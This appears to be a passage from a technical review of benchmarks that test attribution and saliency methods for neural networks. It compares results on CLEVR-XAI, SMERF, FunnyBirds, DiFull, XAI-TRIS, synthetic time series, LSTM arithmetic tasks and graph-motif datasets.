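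Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every kind of data, since gradients did well on tables and RISE did well on time series. This may be true, but their experiments can't show it, because the definition of importance changed with the data. They removed whole body parts for the silhouettes and time series and took one small step for the tables. The settings also varied. KernelSHAP used just 25 samples on images and tables, and on the time series it treated up to 1,251 time steps as independent features. A fair test of transfer would keep the definition of importance the same when the data or the network changes.

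The conventions agree on any input that can't change the output, whatever values the other inputs take. The gradient, occlusion, IG and Shapley values all give it exactly zero. A heatmap that highlights such an input is therefore wrong under every definition used here, and we can show this without choosing a baseline or deciding how to split shared credit.

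## Do methods that find one relevant object still work when several objects decide?

A network that names the object in a photograph may need only that object, but many tasks require combining information from several objects. Two benchmarks test attribution methods on such tasks, and their results conflict. In CLEVR-XAI (2020), the best methods do almost as well with several relevant objects as with one. In SMERF (2022), nearly every method fails on some images when more than one object matters.

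### Questions about rendered scenes

Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with questions about them. Each scene shows 3 to 10 cubes, balls and cylinders on a grey surface, in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. A network receives the image and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" and picks one of 28 answers. The correct heatmap depends on the question as well as the image, so a method that highlights every object scores badly.

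The answer key comes from the software that generates the questions. It represents each question as a small program and runs it on the list of objects in the scene. For the question about the cyan sphere, the program narrows the list until one object remains and then returns its material. The mask is the outline of that object. CLEVR-XAI has 39,761 simple questions of this kind.

It also has 100,000 complex questions, which compare objects, count them or refer to their positions, with programs of up to 24 steps. It's less clear which objects are relevant to these questions, so Arras and colleagues compute several masks from the program's intermediate results. In one example, the question is about other objects the same size as a small brown ball. The strictest mask contains only objects that the program had to identify uniquely, in this case the ball. A wider mask adds the last non-empty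 set of objects the program found, here the other small objects. The widest mask that still depends on the question adds everything returned at any step. It includes a large purple cylinder, because the program began by selecting all shiny objects.

The network is a Relation Network. A four-layer CNN turns the image into a grid of feature vectors $o_i$ without using the question. The network then combines every pair of grid cells with the encoded question $q$, adds up the results, and computes the answer from the sum:

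$$f = h\Big(\sum_{i,j} g(o_i, o_j, q)\Big)$$

Here $g$ and $h$ are small fully connected networks. The full network answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly. Arras and colleagues scored heatmaps only for correct answers. They also excluded complex questions that asked for a count, on which the network was less accurate, and complex questions that asked whether an object exists when the answer was no.

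The table shows relevance mass. The last row gives the approximate score of an even heatmap, calculated from the average size of each mask.

| Method | Simple, target object | Simple, all objects | Complex, strictest mask | Complex, widest question mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
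| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Gradient×input | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Even heatmap | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

LRP and integrated gradients (IG) score only 0.03 and 0.04 lower on the complex questions than on the simple ones. But the strictest mask for the complex questions contains two objects on average, which makes it easier to score well. A method that spread its attribution evenly over all objects would score about 0.16 on the simple questions and 0.32 on the complex ones. Allowing for this, the best methods lose a little more than the table shows, but they still clearly select the right objects.

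Much of the difference between methods comes from small targets. For targets larger than 1,000 pixels, the gradient scores 0.82 (0.49 overall) and LRP scores 0.91 (0.85 overall).

The masks are reasonable, but nobody checked them by intervention. A network might recognise a shape from its shadow, which lies outside the mask. It can find an object's colour only on the object itself, so Arras and colleagues repeated the test with only colour questions. LRP's score barely changed, to 0.87. *VisFIS* (2022) later used CLEVR-XAI with two other question-answering networks, UpDn and LXMERT. The networks answered correctly more often when a highly faithful explanation agreed with the masks, but this relationship was weak or absent for unfaithful explanations.

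The Relation Network answered "brown" when asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, and no method put any attribution on the ball. Arras and colleagues conclude that the network had used a small brown cylinder instead. They are probably right, but they infer this from the heatmaps, which are what is being tested. An intervention would have settled whether the network used the cylinder, by changing the cylinder's colour and asking the question again.

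### Settings chosen with the answer key

Arras and colleagues used the answer key to choose both how to combine colour channels and which variant of most methods to use. They tried several variants, kept whichever scored highest on the simple questions, and then used the same settings for the complex ones.

IG's relevance mass is 0.71 with the best baseline and 0.27 with the usual black one. The best baseline was a uniform image in the average colour of the training data, which is close to the grey background. As in the colour-counting test, such a baseline leaves the background with almost no attribution whatever the network does, which largely explains why IG puts 0.97 of its attribution on objects. It doesn't explain why so much of that attribution falls on the target, since spreading it evenly over the objects would put only about 0.16 there.

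LRP depends just as heavily on the propagation rule. The best rule for the hidden layers shares relevance only among positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+ + b_j^+}\, R_j$$

where $z^+$ is $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron with a relevance of 1. The epsilon rule divides by their sum, which is 1, and returns 3 and −2. The positive rule returns 1 and 0. When large contributions nearly cancel, the epsilon rule therefore produces large scores of opposite sign, and these can accumulate over many layers.

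Arras and colleagues report that using the epsilon rule throughout the network "performed very poorly", although it had worked well on text CNNs and recurrent networks. They suspect the spatial structure of vision networks is the reason. Ancona and colleagues proved that the epsilon rule nearly equals gradient×input in a ReLU network, and gradient×input also did badly here, so the result is less surprising. The positive rule needs little tuning. It scores 0.80 when used in every layer and 0.85 when the input layer has a special rule instead.

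SmoothGrad did best with 300 noisy copies and a noise level of 0.05. With the settings its inventors suggest, which use fewer copies and more noise, it would have scored at least 0.10 lower, little better than the plain gradient. Without known reasoning to check against, a user cannot tell which settings are right, and one who ran IG with a black baseline would reasonably conclude that it is worse than the plain gradient.

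### Why Grad-CAM does so badly

Low resolution accounts for part of Grad-CAM's 0.09. Four convolutions that each halve the grid reduce the 128×128 image to 7×7 cells. Each cell covers about 334 pixels of the image, while small targets average 189 pixels and large ones 679. If Grad-CAM activated only the correct cell and the target were a square centred on it, smoothly enlarging the map to image size would still spread the cell's score over its neighbours. The relevance mass would then be about 0.37 for the small target and 0.84 for the large one.

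Real maps are probably wider, because each cell receives information from a 31-pixel-wide window, so several cells can respond to the same object. If a 3×3 block of cells is equally active, the scores fall to about 0.06 and 0.23. A map in the right place could therefore score almost as badly as Grad-CAM did. Domeniconi and colleagues included very small shapes in their *Where's Waldo?* dataset to expose this weakness in low-resolution maps.

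Rank accuracy, another score in CLEVR-XAI, is less sensitive to blur. For a target of $K$ pixels, it is the share of the heatmap's $K$ highest-valued pixels that lie on the target, so a blurred map centred on the target still scores well. Grad-CAM's median was 0.01, so for at least half of the questions its highest-valued pixels missed the target almost completely. The median rose to 0.58 for targets above 1,000 pixels. This rise is also consistent with Grad-CAM's low resolution, because an error of one cell is enough to miss a small object. It is equally consistent with a method that favours large objects regardless of the question.

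The pairwise design gives a reason to expect that. The network receives the question only after the last convolutional layer, so an image's 24 feature maps are the same for every question. In Grad-CAM, the question can therefore change only the weight of each whole map. Which cells matter depends on how the gradient varies across the grid, but Grad-CAM averages this variation away. As on the hand-built logical network, two objects with the same features therefore get the same score, even if the question concerns only one of them.

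The results suggest that both problems occur. About two thirds of Grad-CAM's attribution falls on the uninformative background, which is what coarse maps would produce. Of the attribution that falls on objects, about 28% is on the target (0.09 of 0.32), compared with 89% for LRP. The target makes up 16% of the objects' area, so Grad-CAM concentrates on it only weakly. Multiplying gradients and features position by position on the same 7×7 grid would separate the two causes. If the target's share rose sharply, the averaging would be the cause of its low share.

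Although the Relation Network contains no attention, Grad-CAM fails on it for much the same reason as on some transformers. Grad-CAM's reliability depends on how the network uses its final feature maps, so a convolutional front end alone isn't enough reason to trust the method.

### The conflict with randomisation tests and ROAR

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps change when a network's weights are randomised. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The results on CLEVR-XAI are nearly the reverse. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM both score 0.58 on simple questions, well above Grad-CAM and somewhat above the gradient. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomised networks are too unlike the network that people want explained.

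Both results can be right. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) study methods that discard negative terms as they work backward to the input, including Guided Backprop and the positive LRP rule. They prove that in a network with random weights and one sufficiently large hidden layer, the map these methods produce is approximately the input image.

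A ReLU is active only if its weight vector is within 90° of the input. Suppose four active neurons have weight vectors of equal length, at −67.5°, −22.5°, 22.5° and 67.5° from the input. The gradient is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the signal coming back from the output. If the signals are +1, −1, +1 and −1, in that order, the sum is perpendicular to the input. Without the two negative signals, the sum is only 22.5° from the input. With many random neurons, this remaining deviation averages out.

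So these methods reproduce the image even when the network has learned nothing. In a photograph with one object, a map that reproduces the image looks much like a map that shows the relevant object, and the method fails the randomisation test. With several objects, the trained layers influence which object receives relevance, and the two maps can differ.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tested Guided Backprop on pairs of small ImageNet pictures placed side by side, where the label depended only on the picture from one group of classes. Guided Backprop highlighted both pictures on an untrained network but only the relevant one on the trained network. The evidence is limited to example maps from a network with 77% accuracy, but it suggests that Guided Backprop failed the original test partly because the photographs had only one object to highlight.

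Binder and colleagues add that a faithful map should change only so much. Suppose a trained layer has two equally large groups of activations, one ten times as strong as the other, and random weights connect them to a neuron above. By their theorem, the chance that the neuron has a positive input from the strong group and an even larger one from the weak group is at most about 3%. Strongly activated regions therefore usually keep their influence. Binder and colleagues recommend the test only as a yes-or-no check for some effect of the weights. (Wojciech Samek, a co-inventor of LRP, is an author of both this paper and CLEVR-XAI, and LRP does well in both.)

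The conflict with ROAR has a different cause. ROAR deletes the highest-scoring pixels and retrains the network. Under this test, Hooker and colleagues found that IG and Guided Backprop did no better than random rankings, and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* found that Grad-CAM was among the best methods. The results on CLEVR-XAI were again the opposite.

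Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that ROAR depends heavily on the shape of the deleted region. They deleted half the pixels in a set of bird photographs. The retrained network reached 71% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed one random rectangle. Neither pattern uses any information about a network, yet the rectangle would get a far better ROAR score as an explanation. Blurring the maps of real methods and simple baselines improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add information about the network.

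ROAD, a variant from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) that removes pixels differently, had the same bias (78 of 81). Removing coarse blobs takes away a lot of information about the label, so the coarseness that hurts Grad-CAM in CLEVR-XAI helps it here.

A mathematical objection to LRP is harder to dismiss. At each layer, the positive rule multiplies relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches rank one, so every starting point leads towards the same pattern. For example, suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other one. Starting with (1, 0) gives (0.6, 0.4), then (0.52, 0.48), then (0.504, 0.496). Starting with (0, 1) gives the same numbers in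 reverse order, so after three layers the two maps are almost identical.

Arras and colleagues reply that LRP's maps clearly change with the question in their 12-layer network, and that the effect may matter only in much deeper ones. But a new question also changes the activations, and with them the matrices, so the maps could differ between questions even if the theorem applied fully. The theorem concerns explanations of different outputs for the same input, such as "metal" and "rubber" for one question. Their test can't detect this failure directly, because CLEVR-XAI only evaluates explanations of the answer the network gave, and LRP could score 0.85 even if its maps for both answers were identical.

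### A letter and two boxes

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* introduces SMERF, which uses much simpler images and checks the network's reasoning more directly. Each image has a black 64×64-pixel background and up to three white objects in random places: a letter, a 10×10 box and a 4×4 box. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives twelve combinations.

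Seven rules assign the labels. Two depend on a single object, either the large box or the letter. One gives a positive label only if both boxes are present. The other four are conditional. For example, if the large box is present, the label depends on the small box; otherwise it depends on the letter.

For the rule that requires both boxes, the researchers generated 2,000 training images for each of the nine combinations that lack at least one box and 6,000 for each of the three that have both, so that positive and negative labels were equally common. They trained a CNN and tested it on 500 new images per combination. Accuracy was 100% in ten combinations, and 96.8% and 97.6% in the two that contain both boxes and a letter. Comparing combinations that differ in one object then verifies the rule. Removing either box turns a positive output negative, while adding, removing or changing the letter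 almost never changes the output.

In positive images, attribution should therefore fall on the boxes, not the letter. In negative images the missing box matters, so the key lists no relevant object and the researchers did not compute a relevant-object score. This leaves three combinations that test whether a method finds the boxes, and only two of them contain a letter that could mislead it.

A method succeeds in a combination if its relevance mass on the relevant objects exceeds 0.5. Under the two single-object rules, all methods except the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and Guided Backprop succeeded on average. Scores fell as more objects appeared in the image, even though the rule stayed the same. One version of DeepLIFT was the only method to succeed in every combination for both rules.

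None of the four weak methods multiplies by the input. On a black background, gradient×input and IG with a black baseline, which do, give every background pixel a score of exactly zero, so their attribution can fall only on objects. This part of the ranking may therefore reflect the black backgrounds more than the methods. On CLEVR's grey background, Guided Backprop beat gradient×input by 0.58 to 0.43.

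Under the rules with several objects, IG, LRP and DeepLIFT only just reached 0.5 on average, and Grad-CAM fell further. The researchers also counted successes in combinations that contain both relevant and irrelevant objects. The rule that requires both boxes has two such combinations, and LRP with the epsilon rule succeeded in both. No other method succeeded in every such combination under any of the five rules.

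The drop also appeared on AlexNet and VGG16, two larger CNNs, and on networks trained to resist adversarial noise. Replacing the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums lowered scores further. Every method then scored far below 0.5 in its worst combination, even under the single-object rules, although the networks were 93–99% accurate. Some of this decline is expected, because methods that multiply by the input automatically assign zero to a black background but not to a photograph.

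The paper also shows IG heatmaps for the same images under all seven rules. The heatmaps look alike and highlight practically every object. In one image, the large box stands out even under the rule that uses only the letter. This is a serious fault when the relevant objects differ. But under three of the rules, the two boxes are the only relevant objects whenever both are present, so even perfect heatmaps of such an image would be identical for all three. A heatmap can show which objects mattered, but not whether the network needed both or whether one of them switched it to a different rule.

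### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Some of the failures in SMERF depend on how its key defines relevance. Under the conditional rule described above, 13 of 15 methods had their lowest score on images with the letter B and the large box. Most of them gave more attribution to the letter, although the key counts only the box as relevant. The network itself classified these images perfectly. These are the labels for four related images without the small box:

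| Image | Label |
|---|---|
| A | 0 |
| B | 1 |
| A and large box | 0 |
| B and large box | 0 |

Changing the letter doesn't affect the label if the large box is present, and removing the box changes the label from 0 to 1. Occlusion therefore matches the key, but Shapley values don't. If the baseline is the image with only an A, changing the letter first raises the output by 1, and adding the box then lowers it by 1. If we add the box first, neither step changes the output. Averaged over both orders, the letter gets +½ and the box −½. In absolute values, half the attribution is on an object marked irrelevant in the key, so even a perfectly computed Shapley map would have a relevance mass of 0.5 and miss the threshold.

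All four conditional rules allow this kind of disagreement, because an object that is irrelevant in one image determines the label in another. The rule that requires both boxes doesn't allow it, since the letter never matters. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* reports that all methods but one failed on that rule in at least one of the two combinations. This is the clearest evidence in SMERF that methods get worse when several objects determine the label, but it is much narrower than the result for all five rules.

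In CLEVR-XAI, the words of the question identify the relevant objects, and objects that don't fit the description usually don't affect the answer. The relevant objects are therefore less open to dispute. The network also receives an explicit instruction about what to look for, whereas the SMERF networks must work out from the objects themselves which part of the rule applies.

Tuning raises the methods' scores in CLEVR-XAI, while the SMERF researchers didn't search for good settings. The best methods used the same settings for both kinds of question, so tuning alone doesn't explain why their scores drop so little on complex ones. But for LRP and IG, the tuned way of combining colour channels also squares the attribution scores. If a method gives two equally large objects attribution scores of 3 and 1, the stronger one has 0.75 of the total before squaring and 0.90 after. SMERF doesn't square,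 so attribution to a wrong object lowers a method's score more there.

The benchmarks also summarise their results differently. CLEVR-XAI reports averages over many thousands of questions, while SMERF's strictest criterion requires a method to succeed in every combination. IG averages 0.67 on CLEVR-XAI's complex questions, but with a standard deviation of 0.29, so it must score below 0.5 on a fair number of them. Judged by averages, the best methods in SMERF are borderline under multi-object rules, which is clearly worse than in CLEVR-XAI but not a complete failure.

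Relevance mass doesn't show whether a method finds all the relevant objects in either benchmark, because it adds up the attribution on them. A map that highlights only the large box gets a full score under the rule that requires both. Rank accuracy is a better check, since a map that covers only one of two equally large objects would reach about half its usual score. LRP's rank accuracy in CLEVR-XAI falls from 0.72 on simple questions to 0.64 on complex ones, which suggests that LRP usually covers more than one object. But some complex questions have only one object in the strictest mask, so the average could hide failures on the rest.

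The two benchmarks give conflicting results even for LRP, the method that looks best in both. Its epsilon rule is the only one to pass any multi-object setting in SMERF, but it did very poorly in CLEVR-XAI. Anyone using LRP on a task with several relevant objects therefore has to test the specific propagation rule on a similar network and background.

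## What happens when the task is fixed and the network or the kind of data changes?

Networks can reason differently on the same task, so a test of transfer has to measure what each one relies on. Many benchmarks instead use the same answer key for every network, based on how the researchers built the data.

### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (2023) measures reliance separately for each network. Hesse and colleagues drew beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings that combine into 2,592 birds, and picked 50 combinations as species. They rendered 50,000 training images with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. They removed a random number of parts in half of these images to make missing parts familiar to the networks. For these images, they counted every species that matched the remaining parts as correct.

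They scored 24 combinations of network and explanation method. For "correctness", they removed each of the bird's five parts in turn and computed the rank correlation $\rho$ between the drop in class score and the attribution for each part. They report $(1+\rho)/2$, so 0.5 means no correlation. For "contrastivity", they computed maps for two wrong species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird in the image, and checked whether each map gave more weight to the pair shared with its species. Guessing would also score 0.5.

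| Method | Correctness: VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Contrastivity: VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Gradient×input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| LRP for transformers | – | – | 0.74 | – | – | 0.95 |

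Grad-CAM's contrastivity is at chance level on the ViT, although its correctness is higher there than on ResNet-50. Its maps for the true species are a fair guide to which parts matter, but its maps for other species don't show which parts support those species. A benchmark that tests explanations only for the predicted class would miss this failure.

Whether a network is a CNN or a transformer explains little else in the table. RISE and Grad-CAM have similar correctness on VGG16 and the ViT, and both do worst on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM's overall score, which also includes how completely a map covers the relevant parts, is 0.86 on VGG16, 0.69 on ResNet-50 and only slightly lower, 0.66, on the ViT. The drop between the two CNNs is surprising because ResNet-50 ends in average pooling and a linear layer, and Grad-CAM is exact for the cells of the last grid in that design. Those cells may not match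 the parts of the bird closely, however. Hesse and colleagues also suspect that coarse maps score lower because the parts are small.

Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. When Hesse and colleagues retrained the ViT and retested two methods, the overall scores changed by up to 0.04 and individual measures by up to 0.13. Grad-CAM's change from 0.69 to 0.66 is therefore uninformative, while RISE's increase from 0.62 on ResNet-50 to 0.77 on the ViT is probably real. Integrated gradients varied least, with overall scores between 0.81 and 0.85.

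The effect of discarding the signs of scores also depends on the network. Taking absolute values of integrated gradients lowered contrastivity by 0.08 on VGG16 and by 0.17 on the ViT, probably because negative scores mark parts that don't belong to the species. Many evaluators take absolute values by default, which may put integrated gradients at a greater disadvantage on transformers.

Every method scored lowest on correctness. The best value in the table, 0.79, corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58. The answer key may account for some of the shortfall, since removing one part at a time underrates parts that can replace each other. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the key treats each part as if the network processed it independently.

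### Inputs that cannot reach the output

A test can avoid disputes about how to share credit by checking only inputs that deserve none. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) does this for trained ImageNet networks with a test called DiFull. The test arranges four photographs in a 2×2 grid but passes each one through the convolutional layers separately. A classification head then computes the class score from only one photograph's features. The other three photographs can't affect that score, so any attribution on them is wrong under every convention for sharing credit. Two opposite corners show the same class, which reveals methods that highlight a class wherever it appears.

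Gradient×input and integrated gradients passed almost perfectly because the gradient on a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class because averaging the gradient removes the difference between the connected photograph and the disconnected one. LayerCAM, which doesn't average the gradient, didn't have this problem.

This result helps explain Grad-CAM's failure on the CLEVR questions, where the coarse grid and the averaging were both possible causes. When Rao and colleagues applied gradient×input to the last convolutional layer, it used the same coarse grid as Grad-CAM but passed the test, so averaging can cause errors unrelated to resolution. But in a second test, where the four photographs shared one network, the two methods located the right photograph about equally well.

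RISE also failed, because its averages give even an irrelevant pixel a positive score. Suppose the network's average output is 0.6 over masks that leave a relevant pixel visible and 0.4 over all masks. A disconnected pixel gets 0.4, because its visibility doesn't affect the output. If every pixel in the connected photograph gets 0.6, that photograph receives 0.6/(0.6 + 3·0.4), or one third of the attribution, only slightly more than the quarter it would get from an even map. More masks wouldn't fix this, and Rao and colleagues found similar results when they increased the number from 1,000 to 6,000 in some experiments.

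LRP did best overall, but only with suitable rules. In the test with a shared network, Rao and colleagues varied $\gamma$, the extra weight on positive contributions. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the epsilon rule, and an infinite $\gamma$ keeps only positive contributions. With values up to 0.01, LRP located the right photograph poorly, particularly in maps at the input, but it did well with higher values on both VGG19 and ResNet-152. The researchers think high values work by preserving the signs found near the output, so the final map mostly repeats what the last layer shows and leaves out negative evidence from the layers below.

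They also made the winning rule fail completely by adding a layer in which one neuron sums the activations from the disconnected photographs and another computes the same sum with a minus sign. The two cancel, so the added layer doesn't change the network's output for any image. But if the genuine evidence is 2 and the cancelling terms are +10 and −10, the rule that follows only positive contributions assigns 10/12 of the relevance to photographs that cannot affect the output. No one would build such a network on purpose, but the example shows that LRP can score highly on localisation and still make errors when the wiring changes.

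Blurring gradient×input maps made them much better at finding the right photograph on VGG19, but not on ResNet-152. VGG19 has no batch normalisation, and when Rao and colleagues repeated the test on a version with it, the improvement disappeared. They argue that batch normalisation centres activations around zero, which scrambles the signs of the contributions and leaves much of the evidence in bias terms, which gradient×input ignores. The two versions of VGG19 differ mainly in this one component, so the comparison gives unusually clear evidence about the effect of architecture.

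All seven networks in the study are CNNs, so the results don't show how the methods behave on networks that use attention. The key also doesn't identify which parts of the connected photograph the network used, so a map that covers the photograph evenly gets a perfect score even if the network used only a dog's ear.

### When an edge filter beats the explanations

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, change the task and the network together. Their small grey images contain T-shaped and L-shaped blocks, and they set four problems:

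- In the linear problem, one class has a T near the top left and the other an L near the bottom right.
- In the multiplicative problem, the same shapes scale the background instead of adding to it.
- In the "rigid" problem, the shape can appear anywhere and in four orientations.
- In the XOR problem, every image has both shapes, each either added to or subtracted from the background, and the class depends on whether the two signs match.

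They trained a fully connected network and a CNN on every problem, and a single-layer linear model on the linear problem. They then compared 16 attribution methods with simple image filters that ignore the network. In the rigid and XOR problems with blurry backgrounds, a Laplace filter (an edge detector) beat nearly all the methods.

The filter's success depends on the images, since a crisp shape on a blurry background has the only sharp edges in the picture. Clark and colleagues urge caution about the rigid problem, where they had to make the shapes very conspicuous before the networks could learn it. Still, as with photographs, a method can score well on such images without using any information about the network.

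A more basic problem is that the answer key counts a pixel as important only if it is related to the label, and smooth backgrounds contain pixels that are useful without being related to it. Suppose one pixel is $x_1 = s + n$, where $s$ is the signal and $n$ is background brightness, and a neighbouring pixel is $x_2 = n$. On its own, $x_2$ carries no information about the label, but a network can use it to remove the background exactly by computing $x_1 - x_2 = s$. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. With $s = 1$ and $n = 5$, the output is 6 − 5 = 1, and gradient×input, occlusion and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all assign −5 to $x_2$. The key counts this attribution as a false positive, even though it is correct, because the network depends heavily on $x_2$.

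The definition used by Clark and colleagues is the wrong standard for checking what a network used, though a doctor who wants to learn which features indicate a disease may well prefer it. Most methods scored worse on smooth backgrounds than on white noise, where neighbouring pixels are unrelated and can't act as suppressors. This drop could mean that the explanations got worse, or that the networks learned to subtract the background and the explanations reflected that.

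The same ambiguity affects comparisons between networks. On the linear problem, the explanation methods scored about equally well on all three networks. On the rigid problem, they did better on the CNN, while the fully connected network had a relative advantage when the shapes stayed in fixed positions. But the networks hadn't always learned the task equally well. On the rigid problem with white noise, the CNN reached 100% accuracy and the fully connected network 88.9%. Clark and colleagues scored only images that all the relevant networks classified correctly, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

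### Right time, wrong feature

In time series, a feature such as heart rate may matter at one moment and not at another. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated 70 synthetic datasets, most with 50 features over 50 time steps. They started from random sequences and chose a block of features and time steps to be informative. In most datasets, they added 1 to every value in the block for one class and subtracted 1 for the other.

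The study trained four kinds of network: an LSTM, which is a recurrent network that reads a sequence step by step and uses gates to control what information it keeps; an LSTM with added attention to earlier inputs; a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which applies convolutions along the time axis; and a transformer. It included only networks with more than 95% accuracy.

The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of attribution method did. Many methods did little better than random rankings, and on the plain LSTM the accuracy curves for real and random rankings were hard to tell apart. In the most common pattern, attribution maps highlighted the right time steps but included nearly every feature within them.

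Ismail and colleagues interpret this as a failure of the methods to separate time from features. But for some networks, a faithful map would show the same pattern. Suppose the informative block covers 30 steps and 30 of the 50 features, and the noise has a variance of 1. A network could add up all 50 features over those 30 steps. The 900 informative values contribute +900 or −900, while the noise in all 1,500 values has a standard deviation of about 39, so this network would almost never make a mistake. It uses the uninformative features, so a faithful map would highlight them. High accuracy can't rule out such a network, but changing an uninformative feature during the informative steps and watching the output would show whether the network uses it.

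Ismail and colleagues found some support for their interpretation by changing only how the data was represented. When they presented the same sequences as images to an ordinary CNN, its maps picked out the informative features much better than the TCN's did. They also gave the TCN handwritten digits in several formats. The maps were readable when each digit was a long sequence of single pixels, but got worse with two or more features per step. The formats carry the same information, but each network was trained separately, so the networks' reasoning may have differed along with their maps. Ismail and colleagues call the mathematical cause an open question.

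Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any attribution method. It blanks out one time step, recomputes the whole map and records how much the map changes. For steps where the change is large, it does the same with each feature, and the final score is the product of the two changes. On one dataset with a moving block, this raised the gradient's area under the precision–recall curve from 0.225 to 0.335 on a TCN. Accuracy also fell faster when the researchers masked the cells that the rescaled map ranked highest, which suggests that the map better matches what the network uses as well as the key. Rescaling takes considerable computation. By the formula in Ismail and colleagues' supplement, a sequence with 50 steps and 50 features needs about 300 maps if a tenth of the steps pass the threshold.

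### Addition and subtraction in a recurrent network

In 2019, LSTMs were still standard for text, and researchers disagreed about how LRP should handle their gates, which multiply signals. As with attention, the question was how to divide credit between the multiplied signals. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) settled this for networks that learned a very simple task, adding or subtracting two numbers hidden in a sequence.

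Each step of the sequence is a pair of values. At two random steps, the first value holds a number needed for the answer, $n_a$ or $n_b$. At all other steps, the second value holds a distractor. The answer is $n_a + n_b$ in one task and $n_a - n_b$ in the other. The researchers trained 50 LSTMs per task, each with a single hidden unit, until the mean squared error was below 0.0001. They then checked how closely the attribution followed each number and what share of it was assigned to the two relevant steps.

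| Method | Share on relevant steps, addition | Share on relevant steps, subtraction | Correlation with second number, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 99.7% | 98.3% | −0.99 |
| LRP, all relevance to the signal | 99.95% | 99.3% | −0.99 |
| LRP, half to the gate | 54.1% | 42.3% | −0.29 |
| Occlusion | 99.8% | 25.4% | −0.69 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.9% | 49.4% | −0.50 |

The correlation in the last column should be −1, because the network subtracts the second number. Contextual decomposition, a method designed for LSTMs, splits the network's internal state into a part due to one word and a part due to the rest. Contextual decomposition and occlusion are nearly perfect on addition but fail on subtraction. Addition doesn't depend on order, so the network can process every step the same way. For subtraction, it must use its gates to store whether a number has already appeared.

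Occlusion assigned three quarters of its attribution to steps that should have had none, probably because it sets both values of a step to zero. Every step in training had one non-zero value, so the network was never trained on an empty step. Covering parts of a photograph with grey squares causes the same problem, though this network has only one hidden unit.

Splitting relevance equally between gate and signal fails even on addition, although it conserves relevance and gives sensible results for the product $a \cdot b$. Assigning no relevance to the gate works far better. Later work on transformers and state-space models has used both conventions, and this test suggests that the right choice depends on what the product does in the network. If a gate only lets a number through, assigning relevance to the gate takes it away from that number.

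Arras and colleagues describe the test as a minimum requirement. Gradient×input passed both tasks but was much less useful on an LSTM trained to classify movie reviews. Removing the words it scored highest affected accuracy 66% as much as removing those occlusion scored highest, compared with 97% for the LRP rule that assigns no relevance to gates. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) adds that this LRP rule gets worse on the arithmetic tasks when the LSTM has more memory cells. A propagation rule can therefore get worse when the network grows, even if the architecture and task stay the same.

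### Graphs with two right answers

Some data, such as molecules, come as graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. A graph network repeatedly updates each node using its neighbours and then combines the nodes into a prediction. To test explanations, researchers often plant a small pattern, or motif, in a random graph and let the motif determine the label. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber et al., 2021) argues that the planted motif can be the wrong standard for judging an explanation.

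One of the reasons Faber and colleagues give concerns bias terms, according to the summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). Suppose motif A marks one class and motif B the other. A network can detect only B and predict the first class whenever B is missing. It then classifies every example correctly without using A, so a faithful explanation can't highlight A. Other problems arise when a trivial method, such as highlighting the nearest nodes, matches the answer key, or when the network hasn't learned the task properly. Faber and colleagues built three synthetic benchmarks, infection, community and saturation, to avoid these problems.

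A motif can also contain more than the network needs. One popular motif is the "house", a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that for several types of node, the square or the triangle alone led to the correct prediction almost as reliably as the whole house. It proposes looking for the most compact motif that still produces the network's prediction. This removes unneeded parts from the answer key, but the network doesn't always use the simplest sufficient pattern.

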